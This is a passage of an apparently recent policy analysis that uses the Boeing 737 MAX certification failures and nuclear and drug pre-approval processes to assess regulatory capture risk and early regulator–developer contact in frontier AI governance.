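The FAA had years of contact with Boeing during development and could have refused to certify the plane, but it lacked crucial information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several omissions:

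- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
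- In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result. Its representatives also had reason to keep quiet, since 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

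### Whether close contact causes regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture broadly, as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. That would include ordinary lobbying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the narrower kind mentioned earlier, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, need not involve corruption. It may happen because officials come to see problems the way the company's engineers do.

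The House committee blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with the company, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft internal survey, many FAA safety staff said senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals.

Boeing's concealment is weaker evidence of capture, because a regulator with no loyalty to the company could also have missed what Boeing did not disclose. The case is a stronger warning against delegation than against early meetings, because the FAA had let Boeing's employees do part of the agency's work.

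Close contact does not guarantee approval. The NRC refused Oklo's application after almost six years of contact, and about 15% of the European drug applications that followed early advice did not win authorisation. Close contact could still make officials more lenient. The 85% success rate is consistent with that, but also with better trials. None of these cases compares similar products with and without close contact, so the size of the effect is unknown.

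*Law Proofing the Future* cites three features that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI has all three. Large technology companies also promote their own practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they are not evidence that early meetings have already caused it.

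### Which conditions for success hold for AI

Early contact seems to be useful when the regulator has its own experts and can refuse approval, and when both sides keep written records and agree in advance what evidence will count. Frontier AI regulation meets some of these conditions only in part.

| Condition | EU | US federal testing | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | A small evaluation unit and an outside panel | CAISI, with help from other agencies | AISI, which builds its own tests |
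| Written records | Reports from signatories to the Code, mostly confidential | Mostly unpublished | Some published evaluations |
| Power to refuse approval | None, though it can restrict or recall a model | None under the voluntary agreements | None |
| Agreed evidence | General requirements in the Code | No binding standard | No binding standard |

AI comes closest to meeting the condition on expertise. AISI can find out for itself what a model does, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS. But the FAA had capable engineers too, and its managers overruled them. Experts need access to the developer's unfavourable results and enough authority within the agency for their findings to affect its decisions.

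Written records helped the NRC defend its refusal of Oklo's application, because it could list the dates when it had asked for missing information. They also helped TerraPower, which could rely on the NRC's earlier safety evaluations. The EU's Code of Practice creates a record of what developers tell the AI Office. It does not require the office to reply with a written assessment, so a developer may leave a meeting unsure what officials accepted.

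A regulator that can refuse approval can make the developer prove that its product is safe. Oklo had to show that its reactor was safe, and its failure to provide enough information was sufficient reason to refuse approval. Officials lack this power over AI models. A developer can release a model while they are still asking questions, so it has less reason to answer the difficult ones early.

Agreement on evidence is the hardest condition to meet. A drug company and the FDA can discuss a trial's design before it begins. European regulators try to keep this advice separate from the final decision by commenting on planned studies without assessing the results in advance, as *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains. AI regulators could do the same with evaluation plans, but AI tests go out of date quickly, and experts have not agreed on how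 much evidence is enough to show that a model is safe.

AI development also moves faster. The FDA can take 60 days to arrange one meeting, while the company in the earlier worked example releases its model 16 weeks after training begins. A process like the NRC's topical reports could reduce this problem. A developer could submit a method for testing whether models can help make biological weapons, for example, and the regulator could assess it before any particular training run. The developer could then use the method for later models without restarting the discussion.

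This would work only while the method still suited the models. The NRC may need to revisit its findings if a reactor's design changes, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule for new training techniques or tools. Otherwise a developer could present a major change as a routine update, much as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system.
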